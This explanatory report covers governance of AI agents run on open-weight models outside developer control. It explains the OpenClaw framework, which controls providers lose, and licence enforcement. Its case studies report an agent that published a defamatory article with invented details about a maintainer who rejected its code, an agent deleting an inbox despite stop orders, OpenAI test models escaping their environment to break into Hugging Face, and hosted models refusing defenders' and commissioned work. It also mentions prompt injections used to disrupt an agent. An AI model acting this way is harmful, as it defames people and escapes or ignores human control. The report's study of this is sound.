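# Governing AI agents built on open-weight models and run outside developer control

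## What is an agent run outside developer control?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about flights writes an answer, while an agent can search for the flights, fill in the airline's form and pay. Most people use agents through a company that runs the underlying model on its own computers. That company can read the inputs and outputs, refuse a request or close an account.

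An agent runs outside developer control when, for example, a person downloads a model, connects it to free software that turns it into an agent, and runs it on a home computer. The organisation that trained the model may never learn that the agent exists, and cannot correct it or switch it off.

The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. A *provider* runs a model and serves it to others. The same company often does both, but Microsoft, for example, builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up an agent and keeps it running. The EU AI Act also defines a *deployer* as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs an agent to sort their private mail is therefore only an operator, while a firm that runs the same software on its customers' letters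 is also a deployer.

Many proposals for governing agents rely on the provider, the company that runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to help regulators and the public know who uses agents, where, how and why: labels that identify an agent, monitoring while it acts, and logs for later investigation. A provider can do all three fairly easily because it can by default see everything that enters and leaves the agents it runs. Chan and colleagues expected providers to account for a substantial share of agents, because the most capable models were available only through them and because using a provider may be more convenient than running a system oneself. They also noted that users can run downloadable agents on rented or private hardware, and that a malicious user might do so to avoid the authorities.

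### The parts

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, is one whose weights anyone can download, though its licence may restrict how they use it. Running the model also requires a program that loads the weights and answers requests. *Local models*, a documentation page for OpenClaw, the framework described below, lists several such programs, including llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. A gaming computer can run the smaller models. For example, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* pairs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with graphics cards that have at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

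An agent framework (also called scaffolding) turns a private chatbot into an agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control, describes an agent as a stack with hardware at the bottom, then the model with an "orchestration layer", then memory, then tools. The orchestration layer breaks a goal into smaller tasks, sets the order in which tools are used and keeps the process going until the task ends.

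A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the framework provides memory by storing text and feeding it back in. OpenClaw keeps this text in ordinary files in a folder, and its *Agent workspace* describes each file. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds a persona and its limits, and USER.md holds the user's preferences. Other files hold daily logs and longer-term notes. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* includes the line "You wake up fresh each session," addressed to the model. Anyone who can open the folder can change how the agent behaves by editing a sentence, without retraining the model or getting the developer's permission.

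Tools are functions that the framework can run when the model's output calls for them, such as a shell command, a web browser or a mail program. They can work on the operator's accounts because the framework also holds credentials (passwords, access keys and login tokens). OpenClaw keeps these on the same machine, outside the workspace folder. The agent starts in the workspace, but its tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine unless the operator turns on a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

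### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. He later renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenClaw three days after that. In his 30 January 2026 announcement of the OpenClaw name, reproduced in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), Steinberger reported 2 million visitors in a single week and over 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users star projects they like. By early March, the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that developers can modify independently.

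The software is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the code. Neither Steinberger nor anyone else can recall the copies.

In February 2026 Steinberger announced on his site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). In mid-2026 the OpenClaw Foundation described itself as an American non-profit with a full-time staff. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working at OpenAI, so the project's independence depends partly on OpenAI's commitment to respect it. The Foundation said 4.5 million new "claws" were being added each week, but did not explain how it reached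 that figure. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, changed installation, memory, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

Operators choose the model and connect to model providers through plug-ins. The OpenClaw Foundation says it favors no laboratory's model, and it sells no hosted service. By default, an installed copy contacts the Foundation only to check for new versions, and the operator can turn that check off. The framework's maintainers are therefore in a much weaker position than a model provider to oversee agents. They can publish fixes and they moderate a registry of add-ons, but they do not see the prompts or actions of agents running on their code.

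### One request, from instruction to action

An operator might type "answer my mail" into the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides what happens next into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence.

Telegram's servers carry the message to the Gateway, the OpenClaw program that runs continuously on the operator's machine. The Gateway assigns the message to a session and queues it. The process can also start without a person. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, and tasks that start on a schedule.

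Next the framework assembles a prompt from its base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills, the workspace files and the conversation so far. All of this happens on the operator's machine, where only someone with access can watch it.

The framework then sends the prompt to the model. If a provider hosts the model, that provider receives the whole prompt, including any notes about the operator that the framework has added. If the model is local, the prompt goes to another program on the same computer, and no company receives it.

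The model's first output will probably be a structured request to fetch unread messages. The framework checks that the request fits the tool's format and runs the tool with the operator's credentials. The mail company sees a request from the operator's account but not the prompt behind it.

The framework adds the fetched letters to the prompt and calls the model again. If there is a provider, it receives the text of the letters and later the drafts of the replies, so it can follow much of what the agent does even though it runs none of the tools. The replies come from the operator's address and may carry no sign that software wrote them. Because letters from strangers enter the same prompt as the operator's instructions, a hostile sender can insert instructions too. Steinberger called this attack, prompt injection, an "industry-wide unsolved problem" in his January announcement.

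The loop ends when the model returns text without requesting another tool. The framework sends the text to the operator's phone and saves a transcript in a database on the operator's machine. By default, a single model attempt may run for up to 48 hours, and the operator can remove the limit. Hermes Agent, a rival open-source framework from Nous Research, uses the same cycle as OpenClaw. It runs whatever tools the model requests, appends the results and repeats until the model produces a final text.

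Whoever controls the machine controls the loop, but even that person can temporarily lose control of it. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though Yue had told it to confirm before acting. Yue sent orders to stop from a phone, but they did not work, and Yue wrote, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini."

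Yue's instruction was text in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. Some of OpenClaw's default rules are also prompt text, including one that tells the model to confirm destructive actions the user did not ask for. The framework can also use code to block a command until the operator approves it, but the Foundation acknowledges that these approvals, like the sandbox, are off by default.

Outsiders sometimes see far more than the operator intends. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, described finding hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security. An intruder could use a misconfigured panel to read every credential the agent used and months of private messages, and to change what the operator saw.

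### Four arrangements

An agent's parts can be spread across several companies or all run on one computer. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by where the reasoning and the execution take place.

With a cloud-hosted enterprise agent, an organisation runs the framework in a cloud environment it governs and calls a commercial model. The model provider can log each call, and the organisation keeps its own record of tool use. Some providers let enterprise customers switch off logging of inputs and outputs, so even in this setup, what the provider can see depends on the contract.

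An agent embedded in a commercial service comes ready-made from a vendor. The vendor gives each client firm a filtered report of that firm's own activity, and only the vendor can compare activity across its clients. Microsoft Scout, a business product built on OpenClaw's code, is close to this arrangement.

A hybrid agent keeps its framework, memory and tools on the operator's machine but uses a hosted model for reasoning. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code works this way. An observer on the network may notice connections to the model's provider, but such traffic is now so common among ordinary software developers that the observer can learn little from it alone.

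A fully local agent runs its model and framework on hardware the operator controls. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package sets one up with a single command that installs OpenClaw and NVIDIA's open Nemotron models.

Bollinger and colleagues work out what each party can see in each case. The parts of the agent that each party holds determine whether that party can change or stop it.

| Arrangement | Who can see its workings | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
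|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted | The organisation; the model provider, unless logging is off | The organisation (instructions, tools); the provider (model) | The organisation; the provider, by refusing calls |
| Embedded in a commercial service | The vendor; the client, in part | The vendor; the client, within the settings on offer | The vendor; the client, by withdrawing access to its data |
| Hybrid | The operator; the provider, for whatever reaches the model | The operator (everything except the model); the provider (model) | The operator; the provider, until the operator connects another model |
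| Fully local | The operator | The operator, including the weights | The operator, or whoever takes control of the hardware |

Third parties can't see a fully local agent's reasoning, but they can see some of its actions. Bollinger and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no third party has "visibility into what the agent is doing". An agent that answers email, for example, still needs an email provider, which handles every message the agent sends. The provider can also close the account, which would stop the agent's email work but leave the agent running.

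### Open source with a provider in the loop

OpenClaw can run in either of the last two arrangements, and many OpenClaw agents are hybrid. It is hard to say how many, because the Foundation receives little more than version checks. The best indication comes from the four practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about infrastructure. They agreed that a local machine typically carries out the actions while a cloud model does the reasoning. One of them, a software engineer, said models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". Four interviews are weak evidence about millions of installations, but operators do have the incentive the practitioners describe, since the strongest models remain closed and are available only through a provider.

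An open-source agent is not necessarily beyond any provider's control, because "open-source" describes the licence of the agent's framework, not where its model runs. Chan and colleagues allowed for this in 2024 by counting a company that serves only the model as a provider. Their example was AutoGPT, an early open-source framework that people connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. By the same definition, a hybrid OpenClaw agent has a provider, though one with only partial control. The provider can refuse to answer the agent's next prompt, but it cannot delete the agent's memory or revoke its passwords.

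An operator using an open-weight model may still rely on another company to run it. If the operator uses a model such as Kimi or GLM through a hosting service, that service receives the prompts. Loading downloaded weights onto rented machines avoids the hosting service but still involves a compute provider, a company that rents out the hardware on which models run.

An agent can also switch between a hosted model and a local one while it works. OpenClaw's documentation includes a sample configuration that uses a hosted Claude model, with a local model as a backup. The framework switches to the local model on any turn in which the provider returns an error. An operator can have the framework try the local model first by reversing the order of the model names in a settings file.

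## Which controls stop working once a model is downloaded?

Providers have seven main controls over how people use a model. They can check who their customers are, monitor use, filter inputs and outputs, limit the rate of requests, suspend accounts, patch the model and withdraw it. All seven depend on the provider running the model. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, notes that companies with closed weights "fully control the points of access".

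Someone who runs a downloaded model does not go through a provider that can apply these controls. A hybrid agent still does whenever it calls a hosted model, so each control still partly applies to it.

| Control | What it depends on | What remains for a hybrid agent | What remains for a fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | An account that the operator must open | A check on the account holder | Nothing after the download |
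| Usage monitoring | Text passing through the provider's computers | A view of model calls | Nothing, unless the operator keeps logs |
| Input and output filters | A program placed between the user and the model | Filtering of each model call | Filters the operator chooses to run |
| Rate limits | A count of each account's requests | A cap on model calls | The speed of the operator's hardware |
| Account suspension | A credential sent with each request | Loss of that provider's models | Nothing |
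| Patches | One central copy that everyone uses | The new version, from the next call | A new version, if the operator installs it |
| Withdrawal | The same central copy | Loss of that model | Fewer places to download new copies |

If the operator uses an open-weight model through a hosting service, the hosting service holds these controls and the developer does not.

### Controls that work through an account

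A provider can ask customers for a name, a payment card or proof of identity before giving them access to a model. This helps it keep out people it has banned and gives investigators a starting point. With a hybrid agent, the check covers the account holder, who may not be the person running the agent. Anthropic tries to prevent this mismatch. Its *Legal and compliance* terms forbid outside developers from routing their users' requests through subscription accounts or collecting users' login details. A company may still share one access key among its own authorised staff. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, which bills them under its own agreement.

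A fully local agent needs no account. A website that distributes weights could ask for a name before a download, but only once, and the person who downloaded the files could pass them on.

Rate limits matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can work all day without anyone typing. A limit caps how much an agent can do in an hour, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. When a hybrid agent reaches a rate limit, its operator can wait, pay for a higher limit or use a second provider. A local agent can go only as fast as its hardware allows. That is a real limit on a home computer, but the operator can raise it by buying another machine.

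A provider can stop an agent most quickly by suspending its access. The framework must send a valid credential with each request, so the provider can halt the agent in the middle of a task. The agent may start running again, since the operator keeps its files and passwords and may have set up a local model as a backup.

### Monitoring and filters

A provider can search the text that passes through its servers for signs of fraud or hacking and compare requests across many accounts. An operator can limit what the provider sees by using a hybrid agent, which sends some requests to the provider and handles the rest with a local model.

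*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the lack of central monitoring as one reason open-weight models are hard to govern. This affects research as well as enforcement, because if nobody knows how widely people use a model, or for what, it is difficult to weigh its benefits against its risks or to decide where to intervene.

Filters are separate programs that read a prompt before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. When a provider hosts the model, it runs the filters on its own machines, where a hybrid agent's operator cannot remove them. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off.

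The UK AI Security Institute suggests that these optional filters can prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated misusers and give other developers a safeguard to build into their products. A careful operator can use them to give a local agent much the same protection as a hosted one, but an operator who wants to misuse the agent will leave them out. Refusals that a developer trains into the weights are part of the download, though people have already published thousands of models with such safeguards trained away.

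### Patches and withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released openly. It has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could take down its own page and publish a corrected version, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. (The number of users is probably smaller than the number of downloads, since one operator may fetch the same files many times.)

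Central control had also let OpenAI send the faulty update to its users. Someone running a local model can test a new version before adopting it, or never adopt it. This protects careful operators from bad updates, but it also lets careless ones keep using a dangerous model.

Providers also use patches to change which requests a model refuses, and a hybrid agent gets these changes whether or not its operator wants them. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent had begun refusing developers' requests to recreate games. Some developers complained that the rule was too broad and blocked work their clients had commissioned.

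Governments can also use this central control. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US government restricted its export on national security grounds, which cut off users in other countries. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought the model back for about a week before limiting access again, this time for its own reasons. From 8 July, only customers who paid by use could run it. If foreign users had already held the weights, neither a government order nor a pricing change could have removed the model from their computers.

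People value open weights partly for that independence. Casper and colleagues credit the lack of central control with spreading power more widely and enabling more research. They cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

Withdrawing an open-weight model can still reduce its use. If repositories remove the files and hosting services stop running them, the model will be harder for new users to get, and people without suitable hardware may lose access to it. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer one, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This would probably work better on ordinary users, who want the newest model, than on people who want the old model because of what makes it harmful.

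### Usage policies and licences

A usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a model, but it cannot stop them from breaking the rules. When a provider hosts the model, it can enforce its policy by suspending the accounts of people who break it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has to rely on their willingness to comply and on the licence, the legal document that gives them permission to use and copy the model.

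Most of the popular open-weight models have a licence but no usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found an explicit licence for 85% of them, but a usage policy for only 21.2%. Developers released 61.4% of the models under permissive licences, which let people use, change, share and sell a work with few conditions. The most common were Apache 2.0, with 223 models, and MIT, with 63.

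A permissive licence leaves little room for a usage policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting their purpose, and it lists all the conditions for redistributing the work. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and separately forbids its use for surveillance, a user can argue that the licence already allows it. The developer cannot easily add the ban to the licence and still call it open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate against a field of activity.

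Three well-known model families show how much the terms vary:

- **Llama 4.** Meta wrote its own licence and made the usage policy part of it. The policy forbids illegal, harmful and deceptive uses, among others, and someone who breaks it can lose the right to use the model.
- **Qwen.** Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy, which covers similar ground and adds rules on high-risk uses and the protection of minors, but the models' pages on Hugging Face do not mention it. The penalties include warnings and removal, which make more sense for a hosted account than for a file on someone's disk.
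- **Kimi K2.** Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets people use the model "without restriction", subject to the licence's conditions. The company added only one condition to the usual MIT terms, which Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes. Businesses must display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Using Llama 4 to run an agent that defrauds people would break Meta's terms, while using Kimi K2 to do the same would break the law but probably not the licence.

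### Who could sue whom

Meta could try to sue the Llama operator for breach of contract, but would first have to show that the operator had accepted the terms. American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 decision by a federal appeals court, on this point. A developer has a better case if it makes people click "I agree" before downloading. Even then, the agreement may not bind someone who later gets a copy from the person who clicked.

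Meta could bring a copyright claim against that friend, because copyright applies even to people who have agreed to nothing. It would argue that it owns the copyright in the weights and that the friend used them without permission. But copyright requires a human author, and weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent and think weights are less likely than ordinary software to qualify for copyright. If they don't qualify, a developer could lose its main legal claim against everyone who did not accept its terms directly.

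The people the agent defrauded could sue the operator under ordinary law without relying on the licence, which they usually could not enforce because they are not parties to it. If the operator then tried to blame the developer, the licence would probably make that difficult, since open-source licences typically disclaim warranties and limit liability. Operators may also face claims from people who own rights in a model's training data, which a permissive licence for the weights does not settle.

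A developer would have to discover the breach before it could sue anyone. It receives no prompts or logs from a local agent, and the agent's emails need not include the name of the model that wrote them. The operator may also be using a version that someone else has retrained and renamed. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a harm.

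Some technical methods could help identify the model. Researchers can test whether two sets of weights share an ancestor, and have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. Developers can also train a model to behave in an unusual way that later reveals its origin. Casper and colleagues think that tracing a model's ancestry could help enforce licences. Tracing would work best against a company that republishes someone else's model, because the developer can then inspect the weights. With a private agent, an outsider may see only a few messages, and identifying the model from them would still not identify the operator.

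Moonshot's condition for Kimi K2 largely avoids the problem, because it applies to large commercial products and anyone can check whether they display the Kimi K2 name.

Chae and colleagues discuss enforcement at length but cite no case in which a developer enforced a usage policy against someone running downloaded weights. They were not surveying lawsuits, so such cases may exist, but the omission suggests they are rare, as one would expect given how hard it is to detect a breach and prove a claim.

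They nevertheless defend usage policies, which in their view can establish shared standards even where nobody can enforce them in court. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 that includes a usage policy, and steps such as making people acknowledge a model's risks before downloading it. Websites could also remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures may influence companies, which have reputations and legal departments, but would do little to stop an individual who already has the weights and does not intend to comply.

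### Anthropic's restrictions on OpenClaw

Providers have much more leverage over hybrid agents. Many OpenClaw users had been running their agents on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, some of them around the clock. Anthropic then told subscribers by email that their subscriptions would no longer cover this use from noon Pacific time on 4 April 2026. A user posted the email in the forum thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. The rule would apply first to OpenClaw and later to other agent frameworks, also called harnesses.

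The agents could keep using Claude if their operators paid for each use. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* reported that Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. Anthropic also offered a discount on usage bought in advance.

Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was capacity. Its email cited an "outsized strain on our systems", and Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted in Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). The restriction is therefore evidence that a provider can act against a whole class of agents at short notice, but not that it will do so for safety reasons.

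The change was expensive for heavy users. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs could rise as much as 50-fold. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* put the new cost of one busy agent at $25 to $50 a day and called it unacceptable. Steinberger, by then working for Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

Anthropic soon relaxed the rule. ClawdBytes, a small news site, reported on 21 April in *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) that Anthropic staff had told OpenClaw it could again work through Claude's command-line program. Updates in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirm that subscriptions covered third-party apps again by the summer. On 15 June the company paused another billing change and said these apps still drew on subscription limits. In October it added monthly credits to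 some plans for direct use of its models, without ending subscription use of the command-line program.

Anthropic reserves the right to change its rules for outside tools. According to its *Log in to your Claude account*, the company prefers these tools to use a paid access key, but "may at its discretion" let subscribers use some of them. It can also charge separately for that use. Its legal terms let it enforce its login restrictions without warning. OpenClaw's maintainers can do little about this, and they tell users on their documentation page for Claude, OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, that Anthropic can change billing and limits without any change to OpenClaw.

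However, a provider can apply a rule to one framework only if it can recognise that framework's requests. Anthropic forbids tools to misrepresent their identity, but some of the information it receives comes from software on the operator's machine. For example, when OpenClaw connects with one type of subscription login, it sends Anthropic a version number for Claude Code, which Anthropic uses to decide whether to allow access to newer models. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw adopts the version named in the rejection and tries again. Anthropic may have other ways to recognise a framework, but it cannot inspect the operator's computer to check.

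Operators can also switch an agent to another company's model with a single command, and the same documentation page points them to subscription services from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. The agent keeps its instructions, its notes and its access to the operator's accounts. It may lose some of the saved reasoning from its current conversation, because one model often cannot read another's, and it may do worse work if the new model is weaker. After the April announcement, one subscriber in the forum thread threatened to take $200 a month to OpenAI, and Axios found that some users were looking into local models. Neither source indicates how many people switched.

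A provider's leverage depends on how much better or cheaper its model is than the operator's best alternative, and on the operator's motives. Someone who uses an agent to sort email may accept a new restriction because switching is a nuisance. An operator suspended by Anthropic for fraud has a much stronger reason to switch, and can try another provider unless the companies share information about banned customers.

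An operator who switches to one of the largest open-weight models may just move from one provider to another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as Willison notes, takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is far too large for a gaming computer, so most people will need a hosting service to use it. To avoid providers, an operator must either buy much more hardware or use a smaller model.

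## What happened when people tried to trace and stop such an agent?

The best-documented attempt to trace an independently run agent began with a dispute over Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers help maintain the library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected the change. The OpenClaw agent behind the account then published an article attacking him by name.

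Most of the evidence comes from the target of the attack, Shambaugh, who described it in a series of blog posts that began with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). But he also published the agent's activity data and set out the evidence against his own interpretation.

### The rejected code and the attack

Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part in the contribution. Another reason Shambaugh refused was that he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

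The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information. In the article, the agent argued that he was a hypocrite who felt threatened by AI, and it presented invented details as fact. It posted a link under the rejected proposal with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later published an apology, but it left the article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

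About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica withdrew its article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out that while readers knew whom to hold responsible at Ars Technica, nobody knew who was running MJ Rathbun.

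### The search for the operator

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

Shambaugh also asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's public activity from GitHub. The Shamblog used a fuller version of that data and reported that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh also tried sorting the activity by time of day, but he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online, because the agent was often replying to other people.

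The agent's comments were of little use in tracing its operator. In one, it reported that its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort arguing with maintainers, but the same comment seemed to name the agent itself as that operator.

The agent kept submitting code after some people apparently tried to disrupt it. According to a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, they had filled its GitHub pages with prompt injections and a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. That string could work only while the agent was using a Claude model.

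Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account, which describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did.

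The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work, including finding projects, fixing bugs, answering comments and writing a blog. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that when the agent reported the criticism, they replied only that it should act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

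The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and by the time he published the operator's account of events, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub. One of the agent's later posts was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that the operator switched it off deliberately. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and someone who still has the agent's files could restart it under another name.

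### Did the agent act on its own?

The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God." The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against people who tried to intimidate it, and support free speech, but not to be "an asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

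Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval. The agent already had a blog and a routine way of posting to it. It did broad research and produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, too quickly for a person to have done by hand. Its writing style also differed from the operator's. The operator's post had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes and had many of the habits of AI-written text. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

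This leaves unclear how SOUL.md became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, since several lines contain very human errors. But OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and other lines read as if a model wrote them. The operator did not know when two of the more provocative instructions, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added or altered others.

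Shambaugh gave 20% odds that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including SOUL.md. They could have sent the agent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story starting to spread, which suggests a possible profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely to blame. Willison found it believable that an OpenClaw agent would launch such an attack unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily tell one to.

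The remaining 5% covered the possibility that a person had posed as an agent or written the attack with an ordinary chatbot. Nobody had documented an attack like this by an agent before, and people do impersonate bots. Shambaugh cited an early study from Tsinghua University that attributed an estimated 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans pretending to be bots.

The activity record is good evidence that the attacker was not a person posing as an agent, since few people could post at regular intervals for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent that had received a single instruction to retaliate could have left the same record. Shambaugh's estimate on that question depends heavily on the operator's word and on the lack of an obvious motive. OpenClaw's saved transcripts might settle the question,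 but they are on the operator's machine, and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

### What each party could see and do

If the operator's story is true, each model provider received the prompts its model answered. The provider whose model drafted the attack could have seen the draft, and a filter might have blocked it. But a request for an angry blog post about a software dispute would not stand out among millions of others, and Shambaugh did not know which provider to complain to. A provider that suspended the operator's account would have cut off access only to its own model, and the operator was already using others.

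Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don’t Need to Be Vertically Integrated* presents this kind of switching as a benefit because it prevents any one company from building a complete record of a user's online activity. An ordinary user may have good reason to want that privacy, but switching also means that a provider looking for a pattern of harassment may see only part of it.

GitHub was better placed to trace and stop the agent than any of the providers. It hosted the agent's account, its code proposals and the blog where the attack appeared, and it probably held a sign-up email address and some network addresses. GitHub could have taken down the attack and stopped the agent from contributing code there by suspending the account, although the program would have kept running on the operator's machine. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and his post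 about the operator's version of events mentions no action by GitHub against the account.

Shambaugh himself could reject the code, publish a reply and study public data. He found clues that narrowed down the operator's location and demographic group, but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Police or a court might also have obtained GitHub's records, though his posts describe no attempt to get them. His claim that the agent was untraceable therefore goes further than the evidence, which shows only that a skilled programmer with a public platform and many helpers did not publicly identify the operator in the six days before the operator came forward.

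Only the operator could read the agent's private messages, edit its instructions and turn off the machine, but they were paying little attention. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they often replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that no central actor could shut such agents down. No single company could have done so, but several could have obstructed this one. The agent appears to have been a hybrid rather than fully local. The case shows that people can lose track of who is responsible for an agent even when model providers are processing its requests. It is not evidence of how a fully local agent behaves, because nobody has shown that this one used an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware. If it had been fully local, the model providers would have had no records of it, but GitHub's records would have been the same.

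### Cyberattacks by AI agents

Hugging Face, a better-resourced victim, had similar trouble in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company could examine its own systems in detail, but the disclosure, which Willison quotes, said it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

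*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software, and they had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Unlike the developer of a downloaded agent, OpenAI was running the models itself. But the public learned whose agent it was much as it had in the Rathbun case, when the party running it came forward.

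Open weights also helped Hugging Face's investigators. The hosted models they tried first refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish the defenders' work from an attacker's. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, to help work out what had happened.

Several other attacks in 2026 may have involved open-weight models running outside any provider's control:

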